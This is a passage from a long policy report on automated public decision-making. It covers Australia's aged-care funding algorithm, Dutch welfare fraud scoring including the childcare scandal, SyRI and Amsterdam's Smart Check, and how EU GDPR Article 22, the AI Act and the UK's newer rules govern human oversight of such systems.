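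Internal reviewers presumably have to follow the same Rules as assessors. If so, they can correct a wrong answer on the form, but they cannot increase a person's funding when the algorithm sets it too low from correct answers. Review outcomes may therefore be a poor measure of the algorithm's errors, since a decision may be changed because an assessor made a mistake, or affirmed even though it leaves someone with too little care. To estimate the error rate, the department would need clinicians to set a level for each person in a random sample of assessments, without seeing the algorithm's result.

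### The Ombudsman's report and the government's answer

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, the human rights and age discrimination commissioners said human oversight, transparency and review were essential. MND Australia worried that the investigation would cover only complaints and not the algorithm itself.

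The Ombudsman published the report on 26 October and found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the grounds were that public information did not adequately explain how the system turns answers into results, and that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on explaining and auditing automated decisions.

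The Ombudsman said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". This is consistent with the official's email a year earlier. The algorithm is simple enough for an expert to follow, but the public could not follow it because the department had not released all of it. On 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out, the department published information about the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but could not yet tell whether the information would let independent specialists recalculate a person's result.

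MND Australia's worry proved partly justified. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often people received a wrong one. The finding of unreasonable administration therefore concerns how the department ran and explained the system, and it would stand even if the algorithm were fairly accurate. The department defended the tool by citing its trials and past assessments, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

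The main recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this without committing to it, and pointed to a narrower process that Rae had announced on 2 July. Under that process, an assessment organisation that thinks the tool has failed to capture a person's needs can refer the case to the "system governor", the Act's name for the head of the department. Rae expected only a "small number" of such cases, according to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

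Referral keeps the power to depart from the algorithm in one place, which should make exceptions more uniform than thousands of separate overrides would be. It is also slower, which matters to people who have already waited for an assessment. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, called the referral process sensible but said the routes of appeal still needed clarification.

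On the day of Rae's announcement, the conservative Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock put forward a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result on clinical grounds and require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. People assessed since 1 November 2025 could have a new assessment if they believed the result was wrong. The Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, according to a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. The petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour, went from the third of four levels under the old system to the third of eight, which the petitioner calls "a fraction of the support".

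In November 2026, a Senate committee called in an interim report for the law to be changed immediately to allow overrides. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee found flawed scoring was delaying care and sending people into hospital or residential care too early. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) had made a similar point in July, but it listed the tool alongside long waits, higher prices and the fees people pay, so it is hard to say how much of the harm comes from the algorithm.

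Yesil, a medical doctor, points out that an override would not fix the scoring itself. The government has announced an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, and plans to publish the result in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers compare the tool's levels with independent clinical judgements, they could provide the error rate that has been missing since the launch.

### The price of an override and the price of having none

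Letting assessors override the algorithm would make results depend partly on the assessor. Two people with identical answers could receive amounts that differ by up to A$20,000 a year because one assessor is more generous. Assessors would probably raise amounts more often than they lowered them, since they meet the person who needs help and do not have to find the money. If they moved one in ten of 100,000 recipients up a level, at A$10,000 each, the cost would be A$100 million a year. With a fixed budget, that money would have to come from other older people, including some still waiting for care. Overrides would also improve accuracy only if assessors fixed more errors than they introduced.

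The lack of an override harms people whose needs the questions do not capture. The department says that people with "similar characteristics and functional needs" receive the same funding, but the algorithm can compare only the characteristics on the form. A woman with stable arthritis and a woman with a rapidly progressing muscle disease may have the same scores today and need very different help in three months. The rules would still give them the same amount, even though they are supposed to match funding to need.

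Assessors still influence the result without an override, because they decide how to record a person who can climb the stairs only on good days. Two assessors may record the same person differently. An assessor who thinks the result is wrong may be tempted to go back and change the answers to make the person's condition look worse. This would override the algorithm without a stated reason and distort the data that the department uses to adjust it.

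A limited override therefore seems better than none. Assessors could start from the algorithm's level and give written reasons for any change, while the department checked whether some assessors changed far more results than others. Swerissen proposes using the algorithm as a guide in this way and then refining it with data from the whole system. If assessors in many places kept raising the level for people with the same condition, the department would learn that a rule was wrong well before enough families had appealed to reveal it. The department now gets little of that information. When senators asked how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result, officials could not tell them.

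## Fraud scoring in Dutch welfare

Australia's aged care assessors must accept the software's result. Several Dutch public bodies have instead used software only to choose which benefit claims to investigate, leaving the final decisions to officials. An official can clear anyone the software wrongly picks, but the investigation can still delay a family's payments, and in the Netherlands it could also lead to official decisions that were very hard to reverse.

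### The childcare benefit model

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households. Toeslagen, the benefits office of the tax authority, pays an advance soon after a parent applies and reclaims any excess later. In 2013 it began using a model to catch incorrect applications before it paid. The Dutch data protection authority describes the model in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. It worked in four steps:

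1. Staff trained the model on past applications that they had labelled correct or incorrect.
2. The training produced a scorecard, which assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare.
3. Each month the software added up the points for every application and produced a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. Staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. This could delay the advance, and the parent usually had to send in documents.

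The staff who checked flagged files could not see which indicators had raised the score, so they did not know what to look for.

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to the director of Toeslagen, not having it raised the score, but a high score required a combination of indicators. Foreign nationals can claim the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, yet the scorecards contained no indicator for lawful residence. The regulator found that using nationality was unlawful, because less intrusive data would have been enough, and discriminatory, because it had no objective justification. Toeslagen removed the indicator in October 2018, but only because retraining had shown that it no longer helped predict errors.

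The model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, even if they also held another nationality. Accounts of the scandal often mention dual nationality, and Toeslagen did unlawfully keep records of second nationalities.

### What the law and the officials added

Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros each, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). The model could have selected only a minority of these parents, because at 100 applications a month it would have picked at most 8,400 families between 2013 and 2019.

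Officials started many of the other cases. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to combat organised fraud, after a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The team mostly pursued childcare providers, acting on tips from the police, health services and other tax departments, and gathered data on the parents connected with each tip. The data included nationality and, only occasionally, the model's risk score. In two cases officials requested data on all applicants of a particular nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this discriminatory too.

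The recovery rules made these suspicions financially ruinous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves and prove it. For years Toeslagen read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not account for a small part of the costs lost the benefit for the whole year. Suppose a family had a bill of €12,000, received €10,000 in benefit and could prove payments of only €11,500. Toeslagen would reclaim the full €10,000. That is 24 times the roughly €417 it would reclaim under a proportional rule, since 4.2% of the bill is unproven.

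Appeals rarely helped because the country's highest administrative court, the Raad van State, upheld this reading until October 2019. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the data protection authority, later called the court's rulings against parents "of an unprecedented seriousness".

The tax authority also kept a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports a fine of €3.7 million for the list, after one of €2.75 million over the childcare cases. The authority typically refused to let people on the list repay tax debts in instalments, and did not tell them they were on it (Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation*). Being on the list also raised a person's childcare risk score, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems.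 An official's unproven suspicion could therefore raise a person's score, which could lead to another investigation.

The model singled out some families for suspicion, partly by their nationality. It did not set the size of the debts, refuse the payment plans or dismiss the appeals. An unbiased model would have selected families more fairly, but those families would have faced the same recovery rules. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

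### SyRI and the secret risk model

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) linked records from different public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. Civil society groups sued the state, and The Hague District Court ruled for them in February 2020. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that officials could not link. Their judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), lists 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance.

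A processing agency replaced names with codes and ran the linked files through a risk model. The model gave points for each indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and produced a hit when the total passed a cut-off. One example of a suspicious fact in the legislative papers was a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year. The agency then decoded the hits, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided which people deserved a "risk report", meaning they were worth investigating. A report could stay in a register for two years, and the police could ask for it, but nobody had to tell the person concerned.

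The court applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to private and family life. A government may interfere with this right only if the law allows it and the interference is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The judges accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a pressing aim and did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked. They also said using risk profiles does not in itself breach Article 8.

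Secrecy was decisive because the court could not judge whether the intrusion was proportionate without knowing how SyRI worked. The state withheld the indicators, the model and the evidence that it had been validated, even from the judges, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour. The court therefore could not verify the state's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, or see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which the judges said was not necessarily disproportionate. But because SyRI used risk profiles and could draw on so much data, they saw a risk that it would link fraud to poverty or a migration background, and no outsider could check whether it did. The analysts' review did not solve this, because their method was also secret.

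The judges also objected that no independent body reviewed a project before the data were linked. They ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, but did not decide whether a risk report counts as an automated decision under European data protection law.

The state's worry about evasion is reasonable for some indicators, since a person who knows that a sudden rise in one bank account adds to their risk score can spread the money over several accounts. But publishing how often the model is wrong, and for which groups, would not help anyone cheat. The state could also have shown the full model to an independent auditor in confidence, and the court said that further legal safeguards might compensate for a lack of transparency. Because of the secrecy, the case never established whether SyRI was inaccurate or discriminatory.

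### Why most flagged claims can be honest

A model can find most frauds and still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because fraud is rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and that a model finds 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claims:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
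| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged claims, or 14%, are fraudulent. An official who hears that the model "finds 80% of frauds" may assume that a flagged person is probably guilty, but the list has six honest people for every fraudster. The assumed fraud rate of 2% is realistic. In a written answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a British minister put benefit fraud at 2.2% of spending.

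The model is still much better than chance. Officials who picked 1,140 claims at random would expect to find about 23 frauds, while the model finds 160. As with HMRC's child benefit matches, a 14% fraud rate among flagged claims may justify rechecking documents the office already holds, but stopping payments at that point would punish 980 honest people along with the 160 fraudsters.

For half of its flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag no more than 1.6% of honest claims. The share of correct flags also depends on whether the model looks for fraud or for any incorrect claim. Incorrect claims are more common because they include honest mistakes. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims were incorrect, a model with the same two rates would flag 1,700, of which 800 (47%) would be incorrect. But if the office treated all 800 as suspected fraudsters, most of the people it accused would still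 be honest.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid the earlier mistakes when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which social assistance applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and treat vulnerable groups fairly. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains that it obtained the code and designed tests that the city ran on its own data.

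Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, including housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. It left out nationality and gender, though other facts can be correlated with them. It used a type of model whose workings experts can read, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flagged application really needed investigating, another investigated, and a third made the decision. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people at home.

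The city trained the model on past investigations. More than half of those cases carried the label "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

Lighthouse Reports compared the first version's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality on four measures:

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
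|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that needless investigations would burden both groups equally.

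No adjustment could have equalised all four measures. The figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled "investigation worthy". Suppose the city flagged 40% of each group and was wrong about a third of the people it flagged. It would then wrongly flag 13.3% of each group, and three of the measures would be equal. But only 40% of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, against 53% of the Dutch, so the city would wrongly flag 33% of such people in the non-Dutch group and 25% in the Dutch group. The gap between 60% and 47% may partly reflect how suspicious caseworkers had been in the past.

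The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had shown different biases, wrongly investigating women more often than men and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

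To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among applications worth investigating, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the rest, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and being worth investigating. In tests, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

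In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications for about three months, this time with real consequences. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the model because the system was, in MIT Technology Review's words, "still not fair and effective".

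Some of the pilot's problems were probably avoidable. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low because a far smaller share of real applicants needed investigating than in the training data. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports has no similarly simple explanation for why the bias reversed. The pilot also lacked a comparison group, because the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' selection. If the city had left a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared the two methods over the same months and on similar applicants.

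### Scoring, intuition and chance

The case for scoring is that an office cannot investigate everyone and needs some way to choose. If it chooses at random, most investigations will be of honest people, and caseworkers who rely on intuition may act on prejudices that nobody measures. Amsterdam made this argument in its register entry before the pilot, saying that the model could select applications better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The latest version of the entry, from September 2025, still lists these advantages, although the pilot did not confirm them.

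Amsterdam's result counts against using scoring to replace caseworkers, at least with that model and threshold. It provides little evidence about whether scoring works better than random selection, because the city never investigated a random sample. Even if random selection is a poor way to catch fraud, a random sample would let the office estimate how common problems are and how many the model misses. It would also supply training cases that do not depend on whom officials suspected in the past.

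A model trained on past investigations can learn where officials looked rather than where fraud is most common. Suppose two districts each have a fraud rate of 2%, and officials investigate 900 people in one and 100 in the other. They will find about 18 frauds in the first and two in the second. Anyone who compares only these totals will conclude that the first district has nine times as much fraud, and may send still more investigators there. A model that also learns from the honest cases would estimate the same 2% rate in both, but only if investigators were equally strict in both places. The groups that challenged SyRI made a similar objection to its use in particular districts.

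The evidence better supports the claim that software makes bias easier to measure. Amsterdam learned how its caseworkers' errors fell on different groups when it compared them with the model's errors. In the childcare case, the regulator used saved scorecards to prove that the model had used nationality from at least March 2016. It could not establish how often officials had searched by nationality, because an employee had deleted the searches. But someone has to test the software for bias, and Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never checked whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

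An office can therefore reasonably use scoring to choose whose papers to check, if it has shown on its own current cases that the model beats the existing method. Good intentions and a readable model were not enough in Amsterdam. The city found this out only because it tested the model on live applications and published what it learned.

### Dutch safeguards and a British test

In December 2020 the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim of the childcare scandal. Agencies have been slower to change how they select people. In mid-2024 the data protection authority warned that "very little has changed" and that agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

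In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism called for a temporary halt to "data-driven profiling" in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that the commission wants the government to show that profiling is effective and does no harm. This would put the burden of proof on the agencies, whereas the SyRI court had not required proof of effectiveness in advance. However, a halt would be hard to define, and the commission concedes in *Principes voor profilering* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) that profiling has no sharp boundaries. On 10 June a motion in parliament asked the government to carry out the recommendations (Beckerman, *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). The Dutch government (2026) had promised to reply in its response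 to the commission's final report.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a similar system, an AI model that picks universal credit claims for review. The department says staff will make all the decisions. Critics worry about bias, a lack of transparency and stress for claimants.

On 9 October, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister told the UK Parliament on 22 October that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. This answer is compatible with the test, because the department does not class universal credit claim reviews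 as fraud investigations. The distinction may matter little to a claimant who has to prove that a correct claim is correct.

The department has used another model since 2021 to detect fraud in requests for advance payments of universal credit. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the model remains controversial and that the chair of parliament's Public Accounts Committee has urged departments to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning. The MP's questions would be a good start for the new test too. To judge it properly, the public would also need to know how many incorrect claims the model misses, and how many of them reviewers would have found by checking the same number of claims at random.

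## The European right not to be judged by a machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect them. The GDPR has applied to companies and most public bodies since May 2018. The Dutch court that ruled against SyRI did not decide whether a secret risk report was an automated decision under Article 22.

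The right goes back to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from judging anyone's behaviour on the basis of an automated personality profile, and public authorities and companies from basing such judgments solely on one. An EU directive of 1995 extended a similar right to every member state, but only against software that evaluated personal traits such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The GDPR dropped this restriction, so it also covers decisions made by plain calculation.

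### Three conditions and three exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when software alone makes a decision about a person that has a legal effect or affects them in a similarly significant way. A legal effect changes someone's rights or duties, as a tax demand or a cancelled benefit does. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human involvement.

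Such a decision is lawful in only three cases:

- It is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

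Public bodies mostly depend on the exception for decisions that a law authorises. A benefits office has no contract with claimants, and people who need the money are not really free to refuse consent. Article 22 guarantees the least under this exception, because its minimum list of safeguards covers only contracts and consent. The authorising law must provide "suitable measures", but the recommendation that these include human intervention appears only in the preamble, which guides judges without binding them. The separate EU directive on police data is stricter, since any law that lets the police automate such a decision must give people at least a right to human intervention.

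National laws fill some of the gap. Since 2017 Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only where a law permits them and an official would have no discretion. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can change its own rules without the agency's control.

The Australian aged care tool would probably count as solely automated in Europe, because the official who issues the decision cannot change the funding level. A European parliament could still authorise such a tool if the law included safeguards. Article 22 would have been harder to apply to Robodebt because, although the debts had legal effects, staff did much of the averaging by hand in the first year, and the article does not cover a person's wrong calculation.

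### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it a poor report. OQ asked SCHUFA what information it had used. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The regulator in the state of Hesse declined to act, OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

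SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. On that view, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how the score had been calculated and SCHUFA, which did know, had not made the decision.

On 7 December 2023 the Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning that includes the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated, and it had a significant effect because, according to the Wiesbaden court, the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never objects.

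After this judgment, organisations can no longer avoid Article 22 simply by having one of them calculate a score and another make the final decision. This matters to governments, which often buy scores or receive them from other agencies. The judgment would not clearly have covered SyRI, where analysts chose among the software's hits and a risk report led to an investigation rather than a refusal. Parents in the Dutch childcare scheme would have had a better argument that the software alone had a significant effect on them, because a high score could delay their payments.

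The Court did not define how strongly the bank has to rely on the score. The overall rate of agreement between score and outcome would be a poor measure. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them have low scores, and the bank lends to all the others. If it refuses 95 of the 100, its decisions match the scores in 99.5% of cases. If it reviews those 100 properly and refuses only 40, its decisions still match in 94% of cases. Judges therefore need to know what happens to the people with low scores.

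### The explanation that people can demand

Article 15 of the GDPR also lets anyone subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's finances too weak. A court ruled that the agency had not explained the check properly. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice.

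The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, since most people could not use either. It may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A lender could say, for example, that the applicant would have passed with two years at the same address instead of six months.

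If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot automatically deny access because a business secret is involved. States can still restrict access by law for purposes such as preventing crime, so the ruling does not settle what the Dutch government would have had to disclose about SyRI.

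*Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024) separates three reasons why software can be opaque: its owner may be hiding it, only programmers may be able to read it, or it may be too complex for anyone to follow. The Austrian ruling deals well with the first through confidential inspection and with the second through the duty to use plain language. It helps somewhat with the third, because an agency can rerun the software with altered data without knowing how it works inside.

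But an explanation of this kind can be true and still mislead, because several changes might each have reversed the result and the agency chooses which one to mention. An applicant might learn that a higher income would have been enough, but not that a different postcode would have been too. Sales suggests that courts may need a firmer remedy when a public body cannot explain its system, presuming that the decision was unlawful and ordering an official to make it again.

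### What the AI Act adds for public authorities

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems even where an official makes the final decision. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and four of them matter most to governments:

- Nobody may score people on their social behaviour or personality if this leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life.
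- Nobody may predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits.
- Nobody may use biometric data, such as a face, to infer a person's race, political opinions or religion, with a narrow exception for police work.
- Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime.

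Like Article 22, the ban on crime prediction contains the word "solely". Police may still use software to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime.

A longer list in Annex III of the Act names "high-risk" uses, which are lawful under certain conditions. The entry on benefits, quoted in *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), covers systems that public authorities use "to evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance". It also covers software for granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits. Nowak points out that the entry applies to an aid organisation only when it acts on behalf of a public authority. Other entries cover police tools that assess evidence or the risk of offending, and migration tools that help examine asylum and visa applications.

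Suppliers can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. A fraud model like Amsterdam's would therefore be difficult to exempt. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a calculation like Robodebt's would fall outside it.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For systems that identify people by face, two people must normally confirm each match separately. Agencies themselves must assign oversight to people with the training and authority for it, and assess the effects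 on people's rights before they first use a system.

Article 86 gives people a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in a decision that harmed them, and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies to any significant decision based on the system's output, so an agency cannot avoid it by having an official sign the decision.

Most of these duties have not started. Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. According to The National Law Review, the duties for uses such as law enforcement and credit assessment now begin on 2 December 2027. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had argued that the technical standards suppliers need were not ready. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general start date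 of 2 August 2026 did not change.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR: Article 22 and the right to an explanation | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act: the bans described above | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act: duty to make clear that a chatbot is a machine | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
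| AI Act: high-risk duties for benefits, policing and migration, including human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | Postponed to 2028 |
| AI Act: right to an explanation (Article 86) | Unclear |

A summary by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists the new bans. It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as covering duties under Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. On that reading, the right began on 2 August 2026. But the right covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, so an agency could argue that nobody can use the right yet.

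Older systems may stay outside the rules even longer, because the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt high-risk systems already in use when the duties began. For now, a welfare office that lets a model recommend decisions has to comply with the GDPR and the AI Act's bans, but the Act does not yet require it to train the people who check the recommendations in how to do so.

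### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, another package of amendments. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make them, but only in the three existing cases. EDRi (2026), a network of campaign groups, objected that this turned a prohibition with exceptions into something weaker. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, also saw a departure from the general ban.

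The change of wording alone would not have made any new decision lawful, since the three cases stayed the same. It might have weakened the argument in the SCHUFA case that exceptions to a prohibition must be narrow. A second change, which mattered more in practice, would have let a lender call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could have made it. On a strict reading of the present text, automation is not necessary if a person could reasonably make the decision. Neither change would have affected welfare offices much, because they rely on legislation rather than contracts.

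The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, resisted the new structure. By March 2026 their first draft appeared to have dropped it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, says that the compromise keeps "the prohibition with limited exemptions". The compromise also keeps the Commission's point about contracts in its preamble. The May version of that preamble, in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), adds that an organisation should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. Lenders would therefore get much of what the Commission had offered them, but in a form that does not bind judges.

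The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the European Parliament has received more than 1,000 amendments and has no position yet. It should have one in February, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The two sides can negotiate only after that, and Article 22 remains as the EU adopted it until they finish.

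### The British alternative

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows organisations to make significant decisions by software alone. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old prohibition still applies mainly to decisions using sensitive data, which require explicit consent or a legal basis in the substantial public interest.

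While the law was still a bill, the Computer Weekly opinion article *Everything, everywhere, all at once* warned that it would leave people exposed to errors "without any recourse to challenge it". That overstates the change, since the Act requires a way to contest decisions. The article's stronger point is that software can do serious harm without using sensitive data, as when a postcode stands in for ethnic origin. Nationality is not in itself sensitive data under either law, so the stricter British rule would not have stopped the Dutch childcare model from using it, although discrimination law might have.

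The case for the British approach is that many automated decisions benefit the people they concern. Sales cites speed, lower cost, a clear record of how the system reached each result, and a consistency that no official could match by remembering thousands of past cases. Someone who plainly qualifies for a permit gains nothing by waiting for an official to agree. A strict rule may also lead organisations to add a pointless human step just to avoid it.

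The European approach protects people who never complain. Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. If one in ten of the 2,000 people affected asks for a review, 1,800 wrong decisions remain even if every review is correct. A prohibition applies earlier, because a public body must identify a law that allows it to use the software before it starts. Legislators can then require tests and safeguards, though the prohibition does not guarantee that they will.

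For government, the British and European rules differ less than their wording suggests, because a British agency still needs legal power to make the decision and a European agency can automate it as soon as a law allows. The European rule seems preferable where a mistake can take away someone's income, because it requires a public choice about automation before the first automated decision. For small, easily reversed decisions, the British safeguards are probably enough.

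### When human involvement counts

Under both laws, a decision is not solely automated if a person takes a real part in it, and the special rights then do not apply. This is a weakness because an agency can try to escape the rule by adding an employee who clicks "approve".

European regulators said in joint guidance, issued before the GDPR took effect, that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The British Act similarly defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". But it lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, which Computer Weekly's article criticised because a minister could set the standard low.

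In 2023, Amsterdam's Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them. Uber said that its staff had made the decisions. According to Computer Weekly, the court found no meaningful human input, partly because the staff did not necessarily know enough to reach a different result from the software's. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a claimant can instead show that low scores nearly always lead to refusal, without having to prove what any employee was thinking.

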